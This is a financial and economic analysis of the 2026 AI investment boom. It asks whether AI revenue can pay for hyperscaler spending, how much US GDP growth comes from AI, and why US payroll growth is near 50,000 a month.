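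Index funds will also be buying during the same period. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December. Funds that copy the index may have to buy about $6 billion of its shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). At the price of 3 December, that is about 50 million shares, less than a sixth of what staff alone could sell from the first day. If the price stays well above $83 into February despite the new supply, that will be better evidence of investor demand than the first day's gain.

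## Whether AI revenue can pay for the investment

On 6 November, Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics estimated that yearly AI revenue from external customers would have to grow about tenfold by 2030 to justify AI companies' spending on data centres, as Ma reported. Starting from 2026, that means growth of about 78% a year. Redwood considers this possible, but thinks AI would have to displace existing businesses and workers much faster than it has so far.

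Adding up AI companies' sales would overstate how much money enters the industry, because the companies also buy from each other. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $60 to run its models, the two together report $160 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry.

### Reconstructing the calculation

Ma's article gives neither Redwood's starting revenue nor her assumptions, but a simple example shows what such a calculation depends on. Suppose cloud companies spend $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. Electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 60% to pay for the equipment. The companies then need about $264 billion a year after running costs, the same as the payments on a five-year loan of $1 trillion at 10% interest. At a 60% margin, that requires revenue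 of about $440 billion a year.

The table shows what happens when these assumptions change. The last column is based on assumed hyperscaler spending of $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in each of the next three years, and includes only the equipment from those years that is still working in 2030.

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed per $1 trillion spent | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
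| Five-year life, 60% margin, 10% return | $440 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Three-year life instead of five | $670 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| 40% margin instead of 60% | $660 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| 20% return instead of 10% | $560 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| All three changes together | $1,190 billion | $3.6 trillion |

A tenfold rise to $1.7 trillion would start from about $170 billion, which is plausible for 2026. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in November, Anthropic's were $16.3 billion in the first half, and the cloud companies also sell AI services. Redwood's assumptions may therefore have been close to those in the first row, although other combinations would also give a tenfold rise.

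In an optimistic 2025 forecast, Citi expected AI revenue to grow 18-fold, from $43 billion that year to $780 billion in 2030. That would cover less than half of the $1.7 trillion, mainly because companies have since raised their spending plans so much.

### Why estimates of the investment differ

Redwood's $800 billion figure for 2026 is near the middle of the published estimates, which range from $713 billion to $980 billion. The estimates cover different companies and different kinds of spending.

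Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected at the end of October in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of $713 billion is close to this, so it probably covers a similar group. The data firm FactSet's estimate of almost $800 billion also includes finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The research firm TrendForce estimates that nine companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

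Morgan Stanley has the highest figures, at $980 billion in 2026 and $1.58 trillion in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed*). The bank includes smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and adds data centre leases, worth $195 billion in 2027. A long lease on a data centre is an obligation much like a loan to buy one, but it does not appear as capital expenditure in the company's cash flow statement. Hyperscalers have disclosed more than $1.1 trillion of leases that have not started yet.

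Goldman Sachs points out that hyperscalers' capital expenditure is a poor measure of AI investment, because it includes some spending unrelated to AI and excludes private companies and most firms outside the US. The bank estimates 2026 AI investment at $1 trillion worldwide, of which $581 billion is in the US.

The investment total used for 2027 matters to Redwood's argument. If each $1 trillion of investment needs $440 billion of yearly revenue, her total of $1 trillion is much easier to pay for than Morgan Stanley's $1.58 trillion, which would need about $700 billion a year.

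Higher spending does not always buy more computing power to sell. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to about $220 billion, mostly because memory chips became more expensive, without changing what it planned to build. Electricity is also scarce. Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to need 97 gigawatts through 2028 and to be 32 gigawatts short. If the equipment in the example above sits idle for the first of its five years, the revenue needed in each of the other four rises by about a third, to $580 billion.

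### A fall in 2028 but no collapse

Redwood doubts that revenue will grow fast enough, so she expects investment to rise more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028. If investment reached $1 trillion in 2027, a 10% fall would leave it at $900 billion in 2028, still more than in 2026. Morgan Stanley expects a 14% rise in 2028.

Redwood argues that investment should not collapse because companies must replace equipment as it wears out, larger operations have lower costs, and each company wants to stay ahead in a race where the winner may take most of the market. She adds that companies could spread cuts over several years. Her colleague Stephen Brown said data centres take a long time to build, so companies would probably finish current projects if demand kept growing, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

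Competition and unfinished projects are better reasons to expect a gentle decline in 2028 than the need to replace equipment, most of which will still be new. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If their equipment lasts five years, they won't replace what they bought that year until 2029, at a cost of about a third of what they are spending now.

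Forecasters have usually expected too little investment. Companies' AI spending plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending*. Morgan Stanley found that Wall Street underestimated four earlier waves of computing investment by an average of 38%. Redwood's forecast could therefore be too early, as her firm's forecasts about share prices have been. But forecasts that were too low during a boom are little help in predicting when it will end.

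Even a small cut in investment could hurt share prices. A market analysis in the Gulf Times article *What if the AI boom goes into reverse* modelled three endings to the boom. In the mildest, investment drops by 4.5% and then recovers, but US shares still fall by about 15%. Redwood expects a cut twice as large, so by that model her forecast that the S&P 500 will end 2027 only 17% below its peak looks mild.

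Capital Economics' *How to think about AI investment* says the investment could be worthwhile for the economy even if individual companies never earn enough to justify their spending.

### OpenAI's stalled revenue

The most worrying news about demand came on 4 December. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes *Wall Street Journal* reporting that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own target. Annualized revenue usually means recent sales scaled up to a full year, so $4.2 billion in a month becomes about $50 billion. OpenAI's version combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*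 (Landymore, 2026), so part of the $50 billion is a forecast.

OpenAI had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. Redwood's tenfold rise needs growth of only about 15% a quarter, so OpenAI's recent average is still above that rate, even with two flat months. But if the pause lasts into the spring, the average will no longer be above it.

The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and said customers had not increased their spending. Forlini also describes strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

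If customers have moved to OpenAI's rivals, total demand for AI may not have fallen. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, told Kiplinger that a move to rivals was the likelier explanation, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing well (*Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*). Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day, while most AI shares fell.

A shift between AI developers could still cause trouble for the companies that build data centres for whichever one loses business. Oracle signed a $300 billion data centre deal with OpenAI in 2025, and its shares fell 9.5% on the news. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter and expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A source told *Fortune* that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. However, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after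 lowering the amount it sought.

### Spending limits and cheaper models

Businesses have been the AI developers' best customers, but the bills have alarmed some of them. One company reportedly spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude models in a month. Many customers have since set tighter spending limits or moved some work to cheaper Chinese models, as Landymore reported in November.

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for a leading US model, then moves half of its work to a Chinese model that costs a fifth as much. Its bill falls to $60,000, of which the US developer gets $50,000. The company could use far more AI and still pay the US developer less. Data centre owners would lose less than the developer, because many Chinese models are free to download and can run on US cloud companies' chips.

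Surveys suggest that AI use has plenty of room to grow, but also that many businesses have yet to gain much from it. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to US Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December. If every business used AI and spent as much as current users do, AI revenue from US businesses would rise fourfold. For a tenfold rise, each customer would also have to spend two and a half times as much.

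Customers will spend that much only if AI earns or saves them money. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. This is weak evidence that spending per customer will grow rapidly. But companies often need time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and the survey was done before the latest models came out.

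### The optimists' numbers

Sales at the big cloud companies are the optimists' best evidence. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, according to the Chinese financial news report *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Azure had grown 43% in the previous quarter, and Microsoft expected growth of 49% to 50% in the next.

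Together the two businesses took in about $26 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $105 billion more at a yearly rate. A year earlier, Alphabet and Microsoft were investing less than $175 billion a year, which would need less than $80 billion of new yearly revenue by the first row of the table. By this rough test, sales have grown fast enough to pay for what the companies were buying then. But the two companies now invest at a rate of about $360 billion a year, which would need $160 billion of new yearly revenue. To reach that, the yearly increase in their cloud sales would have to be half as large again.

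The test can err in either direction. Some of the new revenue is not from AI, and some comes from AI developers that are spending their investors' money. But some of the equipment runs the companies' own products, such as Google's search engine, and the money it earns there does not appear in cloud sales.

Microsoft's orders are less encouraging than its sales. Its backlog of signed contracts was $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier but barely changed from the previous quarter. New commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier.

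Morgan Stanley expects new computing capacity to earn a yearly return of 25% to 50%, far more than it costs to borrow. According to 华尔街见闻's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's report, companies that rent out AI chips can earn 25% to 40%, and those that sell access to AI models up to 63%. These returns depend on customers buying the new capacity at good prices, and Redwood doubts that demand.

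In May 2026, Oxford Economics' *Beginning Of The End Or The End Of The Beginning?* found no sign of diminishing returns or falling profit margins. But according to Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?*, companies in the US and abroad would have to keep adopting AI quickly through 2027 and 2028 for share valuations to rise further. OpenAI's two flat months are the first serious evidence that adoption might slow, though the cloud companies' growth still outweighs it.

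### Paying before the revenue arrives

Even if the revenue eventually comes, companies have to pay for data centres first. Capital expenditure will take nearly all the cash that the hyperscalers' businesses generate in 2026, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). Analysts expect the largest hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to turn negative in 2027, which is one of the warning signs on Reilly's list. The companies would then have to use savings, borrow or sell new shares, as Alphabet and Meta have already begun to do.

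Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row, and it expects to invest much more in 2027. Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, but 27% lower than a year earlier. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year. Its shares rose as much as 13% when it gave that date and said it would need at most $20 billion of extra financing before its 2030 financial year, which suggests that investors had been worried about its finances.

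Hyperscalers sold about $255 billion of unsecured bonds in 2026 up to mid-October, roughly 30% of their estimated investment for the year. Morgan Stanley tested how much more they could borrow by comparing their profits with their interest payments. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together earn about 31 times what they pay in interest. If they borrowed another $400 billion in 2027, they would still earn 12 times their interest payments. Oracle and SpaceX together earn only 4 times their interest payments, and another $120 billion of debt would reduce that to 1.8 times.

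The four strongest companies can therefore keep borrowing for some time, but the boom also depends on weaker borrowers. In Morgan Stanley's model, Amazon's cloud business and SpaceX together account for 72% of the growth in Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers in 2027. If lenders refused to lend to SpaceX, Nvidia could lose much of that growth even if Amazon could still pay.

### Interest rates and the 5% threshold

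Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in September that the AI bubble could burst if the yield on ten-year US government bonds "decisively breaches" 5%, roughly the top of its range since the dotcom era. Lenders want a higher return from companies than from the government, so hyperscalers' borrowing costs would rise too. Sharma expects them to sell fewer bonds and find it harder to sell new shares. Others on Wall Street think yields are only returning to normal after central banks held them down for years. Sharma replies that the US government now has much more debt, so high rates will squeeze other borrowers sooner.

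Higher interest rates alone do not greatly increase the revenue a data centre needs. In the earlier example, raising the required return from 10% to 12% increases it by only about 5%, while shortening the chips' life from five years to three increases it by about 50%. According to S&P Global (2026), an investment boom turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. A yield slightly above 5% will not stop many projects if Morgan Stanley is right about returns of at least 25%, but it could stop a lot of them if returns are closer to 7%. Crossing Sharma's threshold would therefore threaten investment most if Redwood is right about revenue.

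The ten-year yield was just below the threshold in September. It was probably still near 5% in early December, since mortgage rates were close to 7% and are usually about two percentage points higher than the ten-year yield. Hyperscalers' borrowing costs have risen more clearly, with yields on their ten-year bonds up 1 to 1.8 percentage points since the end of 2025.

On 4 December, investors thought the Federal Reserve was very likely to raise rates the following week, even after a weak jobs report. Most economists expected two or three increases over the next four months and then a pause in the second half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The Federal Reserve directly controls only short-term rates, and the ten-year yield could even fall if the increases persuade investors that inflation will come down.

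Economists at Bank of America think a collapse in AI investment would force the Federal Reserve to cut rates instead. That would make borrowing cheaper for companies that still wanted to build, but it would not make up for the shortfall in customer spending.

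## How much of US growth depends on AI

If AI investment falls as Redwood expects, the US economy will lose less than the size of the spending suggests, because much of the money goes to manufacturers in Asia.

### How AI spending enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians estimate it mainly from what people buy. They add up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports because some of the goods bought come from abroad.

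Suppose a US cloud company pays $100 for servers, and $80 of that goes to foreign suppliers. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80, and GDP rises by $20, the value of the work done in the US.

Imports of AI equipment did not reduce what Americans produced, though subtracting them when calculating GDP can make them look harmful. Associated Press' *U.S. economy grows at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter* (2026) put the effect of imported chips and other AI equipment at minus 1.64 percentage points of growth. But the same equipment also added to investment, and the two entries roughly cancel.

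AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose a $1,000 economy has AI investment of $10 one year, $20 the next, then $25, then $25 again, and imports four-fifths of the equipment. After subtracting imports, AI investment adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the second year, 0.1 in the third and nothing in the fourth, even though spending is still at its highest level.

### What the estimates measure

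Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to "true" US growth in 2027 but only 0.2 points to the official figure. Lichtenberg attributes the gap to the US importing most of its servers and to official data undercounting chips. The undercounting probably explains most of it, because even perfect data would exclude imported servers from US GDP. The imports mainly explain why both numbers are small.

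The undercounting probably comes from a rule that prevents double counting. GDP includes bread but not the flour a baker buys to make it, because the price of the bread already covers the flour. Statisticians often treat chips like flour, counting them only when someone buys the finished machine. But hyperscalers build many of their own servers and never sell them, so some chips may not be counted at all. Suppose a US company designs a chip, pays a Taiwanese factory $20 to make it and sells it to a hyperscaler for $100. The other $80 is US output that could be missing from GDP.

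Goldman also estimates that AI drove more than half of the growth in business investment in the first three quarters of 2026. That is compatible with AI adding only 0.2 points to GDP growth, because business investment is about 14% of GDP and imports have to be subtracted. According to 金融界, the bank expects business investment to grow 8% in 2027, about half of it because of AI. AI's half would add between 0.5 and 0.6 points to GDP growth before subtracting imports, and about 0.2 points after subtracting them if they make up two-thirds of the extra spending.

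| Estimate | Period | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, "true" growth | 2027 | 0.6 points | AI investment, including chips that official data miss |
| Goldman Sachs, measured growth | 2027 | 0.2 points | AI investment as official data record it |
| Morgan Stanley | 2027 | 0.9 points | Hyperscalers' capital expenditure |
| Morgan Stanley | 2027 | More than 1 point | AI capital expenditure and higher productivity |
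| Redwood | 2025 | 0.3 points | The rise in AI investment |
| Goldman Sachs | First three quarters of 2026 | More than half | AI's share of growth in business investment, not GDP |

Morgan Stanley's estimate of 0.9 points is more than four times Goldman's measured figure for the same year. Morgan Stanley may expect US suppliers to receive more of the money, or it may not have subtracted all the imports. By these estimates, AI investment will account for between a twelfth and over a third of US growth in 2027.

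Even an accurate estimate would not show how much growth the US would lose without AI, because some of the money, workers and electricity AI now uses would go to other projects. The investment firm KGI thinks AI is already crowding out other kinds of investment, 金融界 reported. High interest rates have also held back house building, and less demand from data centres could help bring rates down. Reuters' *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026) credits recent corporate tax changes as well as AI for the investment boom.

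### Growth in the third quarter

On 29 October the US government estimated that GDP had grown at a 3.4% annual rate in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP Price Index*, 2026). On 25 November it raised the estimate to a 4.3% annual rate, or nearly 1.1% over the quarter. The revision came from stronger consumer spending and business investment, including in AI and software (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

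Consumer spending contributed more to growth than AI did. It grew at a 4.2% rate and business investment at 16.1%, according to 牛 (2026) in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so it added almost 3 points to growth. Business investment of all kinds added a little over 2 points before subtracting imports.

Rising imports and falling exports together subtracted 3.2 points from growth. The remaining 2 points or so must have come mostly from government spending and from goods that companies added to their inventories. Some of those goods may have been imported chips waiting to be installed, which would add nothing to GDP overall.

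The revision makes *Fortune*'s phrase "neither jobs nor growth" even less accurate as a description of the economy in November. Growth of 4.3% is about twice the 2% that economists consider sustainable in the long run. The phrase could still prove right as a forecast.

One strong quarter doesn't establish a trend, though. GDP grew at a rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October 2026 even though incomes rose, and households saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September.

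The third-quarter figure may change again on 23 December. President Trump alleged that the November revision was deliberate and called for an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). But large revisions are common as more complete data arrive. The government earlier raised its second-quarter figure from 1.5% to 2.2%.

### The forecasts for 2027

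David Kelly's forecast of 1.6% growth over the next four quarters is the lowest of those in the table.

| Forecaster | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly, J.P. Morgan Asset Management | 1.6% | Next four quarters |
| BlackRock | About 2% | 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.4% | 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2.5% | 2027 |

The accounting and consulting firm RSM (2026) is more optimistic still, at 2.7% for 2027.

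Part of the gap between Kelly's forecast and the banks' comes from how they measure growth. Forecasts for a calendar year usually compare that year's average output with the previous year's. If the economy grows by 0.4% a quarter from the autumn of 2026, as Kelly expects, average output in 2027 will still be about 2.0% higher than in 2026, because the 2026 average includes the weaker first half. If the banks use yearly averages, this accounts for about half the difference between Kelly's forecast and Goldman's.

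The reasons Kelly has given for his forecasts have little to do with AI. In *An Updated Outlook for the U.S. Economy*, published in March, Kelly (2026) said he was revisiting a forecast from three weeks earlier because of new economic data, the Supreme Court's decision on tariffs and, "most seriously", the start of a war in the Middle East. The shortage of workers that he blames for weak hiring could also explain much of his forecast, because an economy with few new workers grows slowly unless each worker produces more.

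AI shares may still be among Kelly's concerns. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2026 Year Ahead Investment Outlook* described "significant policy and financial market issues" as the main uncertainties facing the economy. But his forecast does not independently support Capital Economics' view of the AI boom.

Goldman also sees the main risks as coming from outside AI, from expensive energy, high borrowing costs and tighter monetary policy, according to 东方财富网's *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Goldman expects AI investment to boost growth most in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Redwood expects AI investment to be slowing by then. If Goldman is right about the timing, GDP figures for early 2027 could look strong even if the boom is close to its end.

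### What a fall in AI shares would do

Redwood expects the end of the boom to slow the economy in two ways. The first is the wealth effect, in which shareholders spend more when share prices rise and less when they fall. Ma reported that Redwood estimates the market's rise over the past year lifted GDP by about 0.4%, and that a large fall should therefore reduce it by a similar amount.

The second is lower investment. AI investment added 0.3 points to growth in 2025, and Redwood expects the slowdown to subtract about that much. A 10% fall in 2028 would then reduce GDP by another 0.1%. The cut would be about $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP, so a 0.1% effect makes sense if about two-thirds of the cut falls on imports and on data centres abroad.

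Her 0.3-point figure may be too low for 2026. Hyperscalers' yearly spending rose by about $400 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $150 billion in 2025, so AI probably added more to growth, and growth would probably fall further if that spending stopped rising. Higher chip prices and more imports would make this extra contribution smaller.

The wealth effect is even more uncertain. If US households own $60 trillion of shares and GDP is $33 trillion, the 17% fall in the S&P 500 that Redwood forecasts would cost households about $10 trillion. GDP would fall by about 0.3% if they spent 1 cent less a year for each dollar lost, and by about 0.9% if they spent 3 cents less. Redwood's 0.4% is near the lower end of that range, but many economists' estimates are closer to 3 cents.

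The next table subtracts the wealth effect and 0.3 points for slower investment from the 2.6% growth that banks expect for 2026, assuming that both effects occur within a year.

| Fall in share prices | Spending cut per dollar lost | Loss from the wealth effect | Growth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 cent | 0.3 points | 2.0% |
| 17% | 3 cents | 0.9 points | 1.4% |
| 40% | 1 cent | 0.7 points | 1.6% |
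| 40% | 3 cents | 2.2 points | 0.1% |

If share prices fell as much as Redwood forecasts, the economy would keep growing even on the less favourable assumption, which supports her conclusion that growth will slow without "a major downturn". A 40% fall combined with a strong wealth effect would cut growth to almost zero. The table leaves out layoffs and lenders' losses, which would reduce growth further, and interest rate cuts, which would support it.

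The wealth effect would mostly reduce spending by richer households, which own most shares. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Gapen, Morgan Stanley's chief US economist, thinks AI money is mainly supporting these households, while people on low and middle incomes are already leading a slowdown in spending. So if richer households also cut back, other consumers are unlikely to make up the difference.

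By 4 December the S&P 500 was 6.7% below its peak but still about 7% above its level at the end of 2025, so there was little reason to expect a large wealth effect.

### Larger losses in Taiwan and South Korea

The imports that the US subtracts from its GDP are exports for the countries that make chips. Redwood expects slower AI investment to lower growth in 2027 by about 3 points in Taiwan and 1 point in South Korea, with a further drag on both in 2028. The effect on Taiwan is ten times the 0.3 points she expects US growth to lose.

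Both countries make advanced chips for data centres around the world, and their economies are much smaller than the US economy. When a US company cancels an $80 order for Taiwanese chips, Taiwan's output falls by most of that $80, while US GDP barely changes.

### Why others fear a recession

Gary Gensler, an MIT economist and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is much more pessimistic. He told CNN in November that AI was "already a bubble" and that the only question was whether it would end in "a soft recession or something more dramatic", as Landymore reported. Gensler argues that heavy investment in a new technology always reaches a plateau and then falls back.

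That is a good reason to expect investment to fall at some point, as Redwood does, but a weaker reason to expect a recession. Redwood points out that falling investment has usually not been enough to cause a recession by itself, and JPMorgan's economists think the same of slower AI spending. They compare the US economy to a plane flying on one engine, which makes people worry more about any trouble with that engine.

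Bank of America's economists are more worried about a sudden collapse, which would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs at the same time. The banks assume in their forecasts that this won't happen.

The Federal Reserve is concerned that debt could make losses larger. On 18 November, it published *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (2026), a record of its latest meeting on interest rates. Almost all the officials there discussed what could go wrong if AI investments earned less than investors hoped. Most noted that AI companies' debt was growing quickly, much of it through complex and opaque arrangements, according to CFi.CN's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026).

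The Federal Reserve's staff pointed in particular to long leases that do not appear as debt in company accounts, and to circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers. For example, Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares in Anthropic, which rents computing power that runs partly on Nvidia's chips. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose money on the shares just as its chip sales dropped.

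Hedge funds are another risk because many buy shares with borrowed money. If a fund buys $100 of shares with $20 of its own money and $80 of loans, a 10% fall in the shares wipes out half of its own money, and its lenders may force it to sell. If many funds have to sell at once, prices fall further. Redwood's 0.4% covers only household spending, so losses like these would be additional.

But the Federal Reserve officials were considering what would happen if returns disappointed, as their job requires, not forecasting a crisis. 东方财富网's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026) also reported that they thought banks and households were financially strong enough to absorb much of a shock. The warning was not entirely new, since the minutes of their July meeting had described how a fall in AI shares could spread to the wider market, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

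The years after 2000 give some support to both Redwood and Gensler. The S&P 500 peaked in March 2000, and a recession began a year later. It was mild and lasted eight months, and output in 2001 was still about 1% higher than in 2000. But unemployment kept rising until mid-2003. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 and a series of accounting scandals also hurt confidence, so falling share prices were not the only cause of the downturn.

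The S&P 500 lost 49% in the dotcom crash, nearly three times the fall that Redwood forecasts. But the US stock market has grown from about 1.5 times GDP in 2000 to about 2.3 times in November 2026. A 17% fall now would therefore destroy as much wealth, relative to GDP, as a fall of about 26% would have in 2000, which is still only about half the loss in the dotcom crash.

The Federal Reserve also had more freedom to support the economy in 2001, when it cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In October 2026 inflation was 3.8%, well above the Fed's 2% target, and almost all its officials expected to raise rates further. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) reported that officials saw AI investment as a cause of inflation. A collapse in that investment would therefore reduce pressure on prices, but officials might wait for clear evidence of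 lower inflation before cutting rates.

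## Why US hiring is near 50,000 a month

US employers added an average of 48,000 payroll jobs a month over the twelve months to September 2026, and 165,000 in October, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly report of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In November they cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026).

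Job growth could be weak because there are few new workers to hire, because employers don't want more staff, or because AI is doing some of the work. Only a shortage of new workers easily explains why unemployment fell at the same time.

### How exact the payroll figures are

BLS estimates payrolls from a sample of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, and revises each month's figure twice as late replies arrive. It first estimated September's gain at 29,000, then revised it to 60,000, and in December to 3,000. The last revision lowers the average for the twelve months to September from 48,000 to about 44,000. BLS also cut its estimate of October's gain from 165,000 to 144,000.

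Sampling error is large too. In its first estimate for September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported a gain of 496,000 jobs over twelve months, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus about 281,000. That is equivalent to between 18,000 and 65,000 jobs a month. The margin for a single month is about 122,000, so November's loss of 6,000 is not clearly different from zero, or even from the gain of 90,000 that forecasters expected.

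One unusual month also pulls the average down. In October 2025 the number of jobs fell by 140,000, mostly because federal workers left under a deferred resignation programme, as the economics blog Calculated Risk (2025) explained when the first figures came out. The other eleven months average about 65,000. The latest twelve-month average, for the year to October 2026, is higher, at 67,000, mainly because it no longer includes October 2025 and now includes a strong October 2026.

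Private education and health services added 516,000 jobs in the year to September by the first estimate, slightly more than the whole economy's net gain. Governments cut 216,000 jobs, and all other employers together added about 196,000.

The net gain is small compared with the number of people who change jobs. In October employers hired 5.4 million people while 5.2 million left their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The hiring rate, which measures people hired as a share of all employees without subtracting those who left, was 3.4%, the same as in September.

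### Kelly's missing jobs

David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated that two years of 2.3% growth "should have led to" about 155,000 new jobs a month, as Lichtenberg reported. The calculation rests on the rule that output growth roughly equals growth in the number of workers plus growth in output per worker.

A gain of 155,000 jobs a month is 1.86 million a year, or about 1.2% of the 159 million payroll jobs, so Kelly must have expected output per worker to grow by about 1.1% a year. The actual gain of 48,000 a month raised employment by about 0.4% a year, so output per worker must have grown by about 1.9%. The 48,000 figure covers only one of Kelly's two years, but the average from January 2025 to September 2026 was similar, at about 43,000.

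The official productivity figure is close to this. BLS reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That measure leaves out government and counts hours instead of workers, so the match is only approximate. If output per worker grows by 2.1%, an economy growing by 2.3% needs only about 27,000 more jobs a month, so 48,000 is more than enough.

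Kelly's 107,000 jobs a month are therefore missing only if we assume slower productivity growth. A shortage of workers alone would have slowed output as well as job growth. Because output kept growing, something must also have raised productivity, such as new equipment, AI, or managers reorganising work when they could not find staff. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, called this a "new normal" in which productivity makes up for slow job growth (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

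Employers also got more hours from existing staff. The average private-sector working week rose from 34.2 hours in October 2025 to 34.4 in October 2026. Across 136 million employees, the extra hours equal the work of about 800,000 new jobs, which is nearly the net gain in jobs over the same year. BLS rounds the working week to a tenth of an hour, so the true equivalent could be anywhere from about 400,000 to 1.2 million jobs.

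### Fewer people to hire

Estimates of migration support Kelly's view that reversing immigration policy has left employers short of workers. Wendy Edelberg and other economists at the Brookings Institution found that net migration was probably close to zero or negative in 2025 and would very likely be negative in 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Employment volatility masks structural shift* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that 548,000 more unauthorized immigrants left the country than entered in 2025, according to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026).

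In *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, Federal Reserve economists Murray and Vidangos (2026) estimated the underlying growth of the labour force, the number of people who are working or looking for work, leaving out the effects of booms and slumps. In the Federal Reserve's data for the note, that growth fell from 1.2% in 2023 to 0.04% in 2026. Slower population growth accounts for more than nine-tenths of the fall. The number of young people reaching working age and the number of deaths both change slowly, so a drop this sudden must come mostly from a fall in net immigration.

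The official count of the labour force is harder to interpret. Rainey reported that it shrank by 1 million over the year to November. But in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures, nearly all of that fall came between December and January, when the agency updates its population estimates, so much of it may be a statistical correction rather than workers leaving. The labour force was about 170.5 million in both January and November. That fits the Federal Reserve economists' estimate of almost no growth, although the count moved by more than a million in between.

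### Breakeven job growth

Breakeven job growth is the monthly net gain in jobs that keeps the unemployment rate steady. Petrosky-Nadeau, an economist who publishes regular estimates of it, multiplies labour force growth by the share of the labour force that has a job. If a labour force of 170 million grows by 1% in a year, it gains 1.7 million people. For 96% of them to have jobs, employers must add about 1.63 million jobs, or 136,000 a month. If the labour force grows by only 0.04%, employers need to add just over 5,000 a month.

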